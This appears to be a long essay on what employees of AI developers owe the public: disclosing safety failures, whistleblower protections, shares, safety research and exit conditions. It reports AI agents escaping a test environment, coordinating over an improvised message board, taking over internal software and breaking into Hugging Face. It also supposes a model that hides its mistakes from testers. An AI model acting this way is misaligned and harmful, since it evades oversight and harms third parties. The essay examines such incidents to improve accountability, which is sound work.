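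Carlsmith thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The best plan he knows of relies on good luck or on AI systems working out a solution. In his view, benefits such as better medicine do not currently justify the risk. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might build superintelligence anyway, and he believes a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try.

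He took the job at Anthropic because he thought he might do more good there than elsewhere. He believes, with less confidence than he would like, that the world is better with the company in it. Even if he is wrong about that, he thinks his work there could still help.

A reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". That isn't quite fair, since a particular person's work can make a terribly dangerous project less dangerous. The engineer has the same kind of reason for staying. But it is awkward that anyone can weigh Carlsmith's arguments that the project is dangerous, while outsiders can't easily see what he will achieve inside the company, which his argument for joining partly depends on.

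The post is a very good acknowledgment. Carlsmith writes that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on every living human, which comes close to granting that people have a claim against the project. He doesn't apologize to them, and perhaps he needn't, given the puzzle about apologizing for an act one believes was right. His estimate could be more exact, because "double-digit" covers everything from 10 to 99 per cent, and readers couldn't tell if it rose from 15 to 60.

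He commits to less than he concedes. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he would get its approval for public writing about his work there, but could write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he can't do the public writing he wants to do, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. Outsiders can partly check this by seeing whether he still publishes. Unfortunately, the approval rule covers the subject he will know most about. Because he disclosed the rule, readers can at least see that his silence on Claude's design wouldn't show that he approves of it.

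Carlsmith also hopes that if he comes to see the job as a mistake, he will "simply admit that I messed up" and leave, but he doesn't name an event that would convince him that it was one. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and another reader rightly asked him what conditions would make that a good idea. Carlsmith says he doesn't want to rule out learning things that bring his views closer to those of his new colleagues. That is reasonable, but he could have stayed open to learning and still set an exit condition with a review date.

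Employees may also have a financial conflict of interest. Carlsmith plans to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see his shares lose value, but he recognizes that the shares might still distort his judgment. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on LessWrong asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe, and that conclusion could cost him a huge sum. The objection seems right. Someone in his position who accepts shares anyway could tell readers roughly what they are worth, since a conflict of interest over $20,000 is very different from one over $20 million.

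### Safety failures

If the engineer discovers that the company's model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people testing it, she should first tell whoever can fix the problem or stop the work, usually a colleague. If her colleagues do nothing, she should go to senior managers or the board, and then to a regulator. People whom a failure has already harmed or put at risk are also entitled to know, because they may need to protect themselves. She can usually wait to tell the wider public, which can do less with the information at first, but she should not wait if everyone who could have acted has refused.

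The best reason for an employee to withhold details is that they could help others do harm. If she published instructions for making the model misbehave, other people would use them. But she can report a failure without explaining how to reproduce it.

Security can also justify delaying public disclosure. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its AI systems had exploited a flaw in software made by another company, JFrog. It told JFrog the next day, well before it told the public. This was the right order because it gave JFrog a chance to repair the flaw before a public announcement could alert criminals to it. Such a delay should be temporary, since the reason for secrecy is much weaker once a repair is available.

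Privacy can limit what she says about other people. When OpenAI later described the incident, it called one affected business "Organization 1". Readers could follow the events without the name, though the business needed to hear from OpenAI.

The engineer has also promised her employer confidentiality. That promise matters because people speak more freely when they trust each other, and competitors shouldn't get the company's trade secrets. But the people the project endangers were not parties to her contract, and she can't sign away their claim to a warning. She can tell nearly everything to a regulator who must keep trade secrets, with very little loss to the company. So confidentiality, like the other reasons for holding back, mostly affects whom she tells, when, and in how much detail, and rarely justifies telling nobody.

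Employees needn't tell the public about every fault. A large model has thousands, and people who hear about all of them will soon stop listening. Carlsmith similarly thinks Anthropic should use its "crying danger" points wisely. This is sensible, but it is also convenient for a company with a product to sell. To address this, employees could report minor faults to a body that collects them, as pilots do with their mistakes, and save public warnings for the serious ones.

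### Broken and rewritten policies

When a company departs from its policies, people who relied on them have a claim to know, even if the departure did no harm. Suppose a company has promised that outsiders will test every model for four weeks, and it gives them two. The testers may have finished early and found nothing. But some people joined the company because of that promise, and some officials may have decided against stricter rules because of it.

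A company has fewer good reasons to hide a departure from its published policy than to hide a safety failure. The policy is already public, and disclosing that a test lasted two weeks would not help anyone misuse the model. The company may have a confidential reason for cutting the test short, such as an attack on the testers' computers, but it can usually admit the change and explain it later.

Rewriting a policy is harder to judge than breaking it. Carlsmith discusses complaints that Anthropic quietly weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. One complaint was that the policy's security requirements had been relaxed and no longer covered employees with access to the model itself. He hadn't looked into the details and thought the changes might have been reasonable, but he concluded that such voluntary policies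 have limits even when a company follows its own procedure for amending them. Some early investors also apparently got the impression that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI. Carlsmith thinks breaking such a commitment would count against the company in a way that giving up a genuine reluctance would not.

The distinction matters more for blame than for disclosure. Someone who invested or took a job because of the old policy needs to know about the new one either way. An employee who notices an unannounced change could ask the company to publish the old and new versions side by side, with the reason for the change.

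This might make companies promise less, because a company has a reason to write vague policies if nobody can catch it breaking them. That is a good argument for making some policies compulsory, as California has now done for the largest developers.

### The right to warn

In 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law would have given him little protection. Anthropic also used to have secret agreements of this kind, but it has stopped using them and no longer enforces them.

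That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. The signatories asked companies to allow criticism about risk, provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protect employees who go public after other channels have failed. They accepted that trade secrets deserve protection.

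Kokotajlo probably did more than he had to. A large enough personal loss can override a duty to disclose, at least when the warning would make little difference. But the engineer can't treat every loss as an excuse. The company pays her to take part in something that endangers other people, so those people can expect her to risk more than a passer-by who found the same document. If she knew of a fault that could kill thousands and nobody else would report it, losing her bonus would hardly justify keeping quiet.

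### What the law protects

California passed the first American law with whistleblower protections written for employees of AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known to meet that threshold in January 2026, though other companies may well have passed it since.

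California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger that could lead to a catastrophe, or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. These employees may report the danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. The law also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a protected employee can report that her company has broken its framework without having to show that anyone is in danger.

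In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure reporting channel and the requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace, but she thinks the law falls short. One weakness is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A court might decide that an engineer who finds faults doesn't qualify because the company hired her to train models. The law also sets a high threshold for danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

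Since August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. A worker may go to her employer's reporting channel or straight to the authorities. The directive protects her for going public only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. She needs reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach, but not proof.

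The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Voters gave Democrats majorities in both houses of that Congress in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

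| | Whom it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 |
| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors and former staff | A breach of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Employees, contractors and former staff | A "substantial and specific" danger, a security weakness, or a breach of federal law on AI |

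Suppose the engineer finds a fault that could kill 20 people. SB 53 would probably not protect a report about the danger itself, because 20 deaths is too few. The EU directive would protect a colleague in Dublin if the fault also involved a breach of the AI Act. The federal bill would probably protect the engineer in the United States even without a breach, which is why Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far.

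Even a good law may be hard to use. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and an employee thinking about speaking up may not be able to either.

The state protections could also disappear. Saxena (2026), reporting from the office of one of the bill's sponsors in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If SB 53's whistleblower provisions were displaced before Congress passed its own, the engineer would have less protection than she has now.

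### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began to escape from their test environment onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets people share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). OpenAI found evidence of its involvement on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

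This was prompt if counted from 20 July, but OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, but the leaders of incident response didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

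OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these dates, since they make it look worse. It acknowledges only that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The dates support Axios' account, though the signs are easier to recognize now that the outcome is known.

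OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents did. They published 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. So the public has an independent account of the week of the attack, but not of May and June, when staff might have prevented it. An employee who helped arrange the review could have argued that it should cover events from May onward.

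It was reasonable to leave the on-call staff unnamed. Their names would add little to what the public needs to know, and people who expect to be named in the newspaper may write down less next time.

Someone on the team that noticed the activity in May could have written to the leaders responsible for incident response. The choice in June was harder, because responders see many alerts and most come to nothing. Suppose a responder thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that the agents will go on to attack someone. An attack has a cost of 300 and stopping the test has a cost of 20. Stopping it avoids an expected cost of

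300 ÷ 50 = 6,

which is less than 20, so she lets it run. But suppose that telling a senior leader has a cost of only 1, and that if the danger is real, the leader will prevent the attack half the time. Telling the leader avoids an expected cost of 3, which is more than 1. So the on-call staff may have been right to let the test continue, and it would still have been a mistake not to make sure that a leader knew about the message board. On 6 July, anyone who understood how the agents were communicating could have asked for the tests to stay off until the leaders understood it too.

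Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the escape and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect her, and that is a real gap. But OpenAI employees didn't need a new law to message the head of incident response. OpenAI now plans to specify which warning signs staff must report and who can decide to pause a test. Having those rules in June might have done more good than any statute.

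### The Medicare breach

OpenAI's other disclosure concerned a breach of a portal for Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of the breach in August 2026 and reported it in September. In October it said it had handled the matter badly.

This delay was different because OpenAI knew by August that there had been a breach, whereas in June its staff had only seen signs they didn't understand. The company's first duty was to tell the agency that runs Medicare, which could secure the portal and find out whether anyone had seen patients' records. Any patients whose records were exposed also had a right to know, since they might need to watch for fraud. Privacy and security were good reasons to withhold details from the public, but they didn't justify delaying notice to the agency.

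Companies often delay a report because they don't yet know exactly what happened, but they can say so in a first report. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it had found some stolen credentials and didn't yet know whether the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face's answers helped settle the question. A short, tentative message to the Medicare agency in August might have been just as useful.

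An employee who knew about the breach in August could have asked in writing who would tell the agency, and by when. If that date passed without a report, she could have gone to the company's lawyers and then to its board. If they also did nothing, she would have had a strong moral reason to call the agency herself, without publishing anything. SB 53 lets some employees report to federal authorities, but a breach of a health insurance portal might not count as a catastrophe, so she could have been risking her job.

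## What employees of AI developers may owe beyond disclosure

Suppose the employee does call the Medicare agency. She has told the people who most needed to know, but she has also spent years helping to build something dangerous, and the company has paid her well for it. She may still have to accept some blame, give up some of the money, work to reduce the danger, or leave.

### Accepting blame without a licensing board

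A structural engineer who approves a dangerous design can lose her licence, which bars her from approving designs for any employer. Nobody licenses AI engineers, so if a company fires one for hiding a fault, a competitor can hire her the following week. No professional body can therefore impose the limited public penalty that Walzer wanted, and if Levy is right, an engineer whose work was justified wouldn't deserve one anyway.

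The engineer can still let other people judge her. After an accident, a court or legislative committee will want to know who knew about the danger, and when. The employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 argued that, without effective government oversight, they were "among the few people" who could hold AI companies accountable, as The Hill reported. They were claiming a right to speak, but if the engineer is one of the few people who can answer such questions, she also has a duty to testify when an official inquiry asks, and to talk about her own decisions as well as her managers'. If honest answers could send her to prison, she may ask for immunity first, as long as she then tells everything.

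Companies commonly promise to pay their senior officers' legal costs, and sometimes any damages too. An engineer may let the company pay for her lawyer, since defending a lawsuit could bankrupt her before anyone decides whether she did wrong. But if she hid a fault and a court fines her for it, she shouldn't ask the company to pay the fine.

Junior staff usually bear less responsibility than executives. Suppose someone uses a company's model to cause a blackout that kills thirty people. A junior engineer helped train the model. A vice president read a warning from the testers, kept it to himself and approved the release. He knew more than she did and could have stopped the release, so he should resign. She should explain what she built and what she checked. If she announces that she takes full responsibility, she makes it easier for him to keep his job.

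Rank is only a rough guide to how much an employee owes, because the person on call at night may have seen an alert that the chief executive never heard about. People should lose their positions for hiding or ignoring a danger, but not for honestly misjudging it, because otherwise their colleagues will stop writing things down.

If stepping aside after an accident is left to conscience, scrupulous people will do it and callous ones will stay in charge of the models. A company could reduce this problem by requiring a named executive to sign every decision to release a model, with the testers' warnings attached. The executive would agree beforehand to resign if they had left out a warning.

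### Pay and shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company's value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. An employee who owned one hundred-thousandth of the company would have had shares worth $20 million at first and $13 million afterwards. Slavny thinks fairness can require people to pay in proportion to what they gain from a risky activity. If so, employees with shares like these are obvious candidates to pay.

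Much of an AI engineer's salary is ordinary pay for her work, and the public also benefits from AI. But suppose she makes $900,000 a year in pay and shares, and could make $400,000 writing software for an airline. The AI project pays her an extra $500,000. Some of that may be for longer hours, but it is still far more than her neighbour gains from a chatbot that helps him with his taxes.

If she divided $500,000 among the 8 billion people the project endangers, each would get less than a hundredth of a cent. She could instead give it to a good cause, such as mosquito nets, which would save lives and help some of the people she endangers, but everyone else would get nothing for the risk. She would do better to fund independent testing of AI models, or defences against the attacks they make easier, because these could lower the risk for everyone.

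But employees' donations could make outside reviews of their company less impartial. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it could be hard to find impartial outside reviewers for the company's risk reports, partly because its employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the job. If the engineer gives $500,000 a year to a group that inspects her employer, its staff may hesitate to write something that costs her employer money. To avoid this, she could give through a fund that doesn't tell groups whose money they are getting, or choose groups that will never review her company.

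An employee who pledges to give money later still has a conflict of interest until she gives it. Suppose she promises half of her shares to charity when she retires. Every rise in the share price now helps the charity as well as her, so she may start to think of staying at the company, and of keeping quiet about bad news, as ways of helping the poor. She can avoid most of this conflict by selling her shares as soon as she is allowed to and giving a fixed amount every year.

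### When safety research lowers the risk

The engineer could also ask to work on safety full time, which seems like the most natural way to make amends. However, this may not reduce the danger if her employer uses the results to develop AI faster.

Suppose each new model has a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company plans to train five of them. The total risk is about

5 × 0.4% = 2%.

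Her research halves the risk from each model to 0.2 per cent. If the company still trains five models, the total risk falls to about 1 per cent. If her success leads it to train ten, the total is about 2 per cent again, and if it trains fifteen, the total rises to 3 per cent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic about this kind of work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks good practices spread. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

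In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the tactic with recruits, although he suspects that some of them name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. If its safety practices are still far from good enough, as he believes, the other companies join the race and copy the inadequate practices.

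The two men could both accept the arithmetic above and still disagree about how many more models companies will train because of Anthropic. Showing that a piece of safety research helps the product doesn't settle the matter either. Karnofsky describes the filters that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff had to make the filters cheap to run and deal with customers whose requests were wrongly blocked. A cheaper filter that makes fewer mistakes helps sales, but the company is also less likely to turn it off.

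The effect of safety research on a release depends on what the company would have done if the research had failed. If the company would have released the model anyway, the research made the release safer, but if it would have held the model back, the research led to a release that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Safety research can therefore do the most good at a company that wouldn't have waited for it, though such a company may also ignore the results.

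The danger of speeding up AI development is smaller when safety staff come from the teams that make models more capable. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from teams such as pre-training, and was moving more than 100 others. So the engineer should ask for a transfer from training to safety rather than for extra people to do safety work beside her. She should also ask what the company will refuse to do until that work is finished.

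### An open letter with the employer's blessing

The engineer promised her town that she would work for rules that bind every company. In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of AI companies took a step toward such rules when they asked the American government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

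This is voice in Hirschman's sense, and managers can't ignore a thousand employees as easily as one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. An employee who has kept her worries to herself can now see that the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI are worried too.

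Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admires how the organizers worded the request. They asked for preparations for a slowdown rather than the slowdown itself, so people could sign even if they disagreed about how large the danger was or when to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives the example of Danny Sawyer at Google, who thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

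Most employees probably risked very little by signing, since Amodei signed and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording. Employees who sign a letter that their own company helped shape are hardly dissenting. The signatories also didn't say what they would do if the government refused.

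It is hard to tell what the letter achieved. Altman said that week that the world might have to pace AI development, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. But OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only a week earlier, which gave him a good reason to say so even without the letter.

The engineer should sign such a letter if she agrees with it, since the government may take more notice of a request from people who build the technology. But she shouldn't consider it much of a sacrifice. She would show more independence by supporting a specific bill that her employer opposes. Schulman also wants companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved, and the engineer could ask her managers what they have done about that.

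### When a company drops its pledge

Until February 2026, an Anthropic employee might have thought that the company had set the condition under which she would leave. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

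Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, including that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone.

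Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted people's judgment. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need protection from state-backed thieves within two years. He saw no realistic way to provide that protection in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. Concluding that a model needed it could badly damage the company, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it didn't, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He also argues that if one company paused today, it would look alarmist and its rivals would carry on.

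In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write that they reacted badly to the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The company kept its existing safeguards, and the old pledge had always had an escape clause in case competitors were less careful. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risk from its models and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met one of these goals, an automated way to find holes in its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Williams and Freund still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that is too dangerous, and they point out that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

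In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the policy change in advance, but he thinks the company broke a promise that people had relied on. Critics mostly don't argue that it should have kept a bad pledge. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka believes this helped them justify working there.

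If he is right, an employee who told a worried friend that the company would pause if things got too dangerous now has a small but definite duty to tell that friend the pledge is gone. She may not have lied, but her friend may still feel safer because of what she said.

The change also matters to anyone who tied her departure to the pledge. Suppose an employee wrote in 2025, "I'll leave if the company trains a model that its policy says it must not train." After February, the company could train the model she had in mind without triggering her condition, because the policy no longer ruled it out. By July, Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so the policy she was relying on had kept changing even though she had not reworded her condition.

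She could hold the company to the 2025 wording instead. But Anthropic had deliberately left its strictest safeguards largely undefined, so she and her managers could argue for months about whether the company had put them in place. And if she treated any weakening of the policy as a reason to leave, she might have to resign over a sensible correction.

An employee would do better to name the event she is worried about. For example, version 3.0 of the policy requires Anthropic's board to approve a risk report if the company's decision to go ahead depends partly on how little risk it adds to the risk from others. She could decide in advance to leave, or at least to have someone else reconsider her reasons for staying, the first time the board approves such a report. If a later version dropped the board's vote, her plan would still apply when anyone else made the same kind of decision.

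Karnofsky's worry about distorted judgment applies to her too. That is another reason to let someone else decide whether her condition has been met, as Maria does for the engineer. Karnofsky has a private document about the circumstances in which a company should pause on its own, and he may publish it in some form. Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether those circumstances have arisen.

In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training by about six weeks, although it was no longer pledged to do so. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the decision. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Amodei called the delays costly, but six weeks is short, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped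 on the news. A company can therefore slow down without a pledge, but an employee could not have planned her departure around this pause.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. He thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure to compete.

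Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors before he left. But he expected that companies under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, and he worried that models were becoming harder to monitor. An exit condition like the engineer's might never have been met in his case. That doesn't make his reasons defective, because a person can also leave when she stops believing the argument for staying.

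In posts that appear in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he responded to the argument that someone else will build the technology anyway. He wrote that a private company that accepts the race is taking an arrogant gamble and should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. He thinks there may be one, since the attack on Hugging Face made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down.

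This is a good argument against a company that treats the race as inevitable. It is weaker against the engineer, who may make her company safer even if the company is wrong to race. Coxon also had less reason than she does to fear that leaving would raise the risk, because his job was to help make models more capable.

He gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees must stay for six before any shares become theirs. He pointed out that he no longer gained from a higher company valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. According to Mills, other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably kept their shares. Giving up money removes one reason to distrust a person who issues a warning, though it doesn't make the warning true.

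The clearest effect of Coxon's resignation was a public reply the next day from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Prompting a senior employee to give the public his own estimate of the risk is more than most exit conditions would achieve. Amodei also called for slower development later that month, but the summer's incidents had already given him reason to.

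Leaving didn't settle whatever Coxon owed for three years of work on pre-training. But he also warned the public and urged other researchers to demand different conditions, and his announcement drew more than 115 million views. Speaking out may well do more good than resigning quietly and then making a large donation.

### The engineer's commitments

The commitments below were invented for this report, and no real employee or company has adopted them. The engineer could give a copy to her manager and another to Maria, her former colleague.

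| What she commits to | Why |
|---|---|
| I'll tell anyone who asks how dangerous I think the project is. If I've reassured someone by mentioning a company policy and the policy changes, I'll tell them within a week. | They bear the risk, and they may have relied on what I said. |
| I'll report serious faults to someone who can fix them. If nobody inside the company acts, I'll go to a regulator. | My reason for staying is that I help to protect people. |
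| If something goes wrong, I'll answer an official inquiry's questions about my own decisions. I won't ask the company to pay a fine for anything I hid. | I shouldn't be the only judge of what I did. |
| If I hide a serious fault, I'll give up working on powerful models. | People need a reason to trust whoever does this work. |
| I'll give away $500,000 a year to protect people from dangerous AI, but not to groups that inspect my employer. I'll sell my shares as soon as I may. | I'm paid extra for a risk that other people bear, and shares could bias my judgment. |
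| I'll ask to move from training to safety. Before each project, I'll ask what the company will do if it fails. | Safety work may only help the company to move faster. |
| I'll support rules that bind every company, even if my employer opposes them, and tell my town each month what I've done. | I should help to make choices like mine rarer. |
| I'll keep to the exit conditions I wrote in January. If the company weakens a policy they depend on, the January wording still applies to me. | I may take part only while the facts that justify it remain true. |

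A colleague who supports her parents, or whose visa depends on the job, could reasonably give less money and take longer to leave. She could still make the same promise about answering an inquiry.
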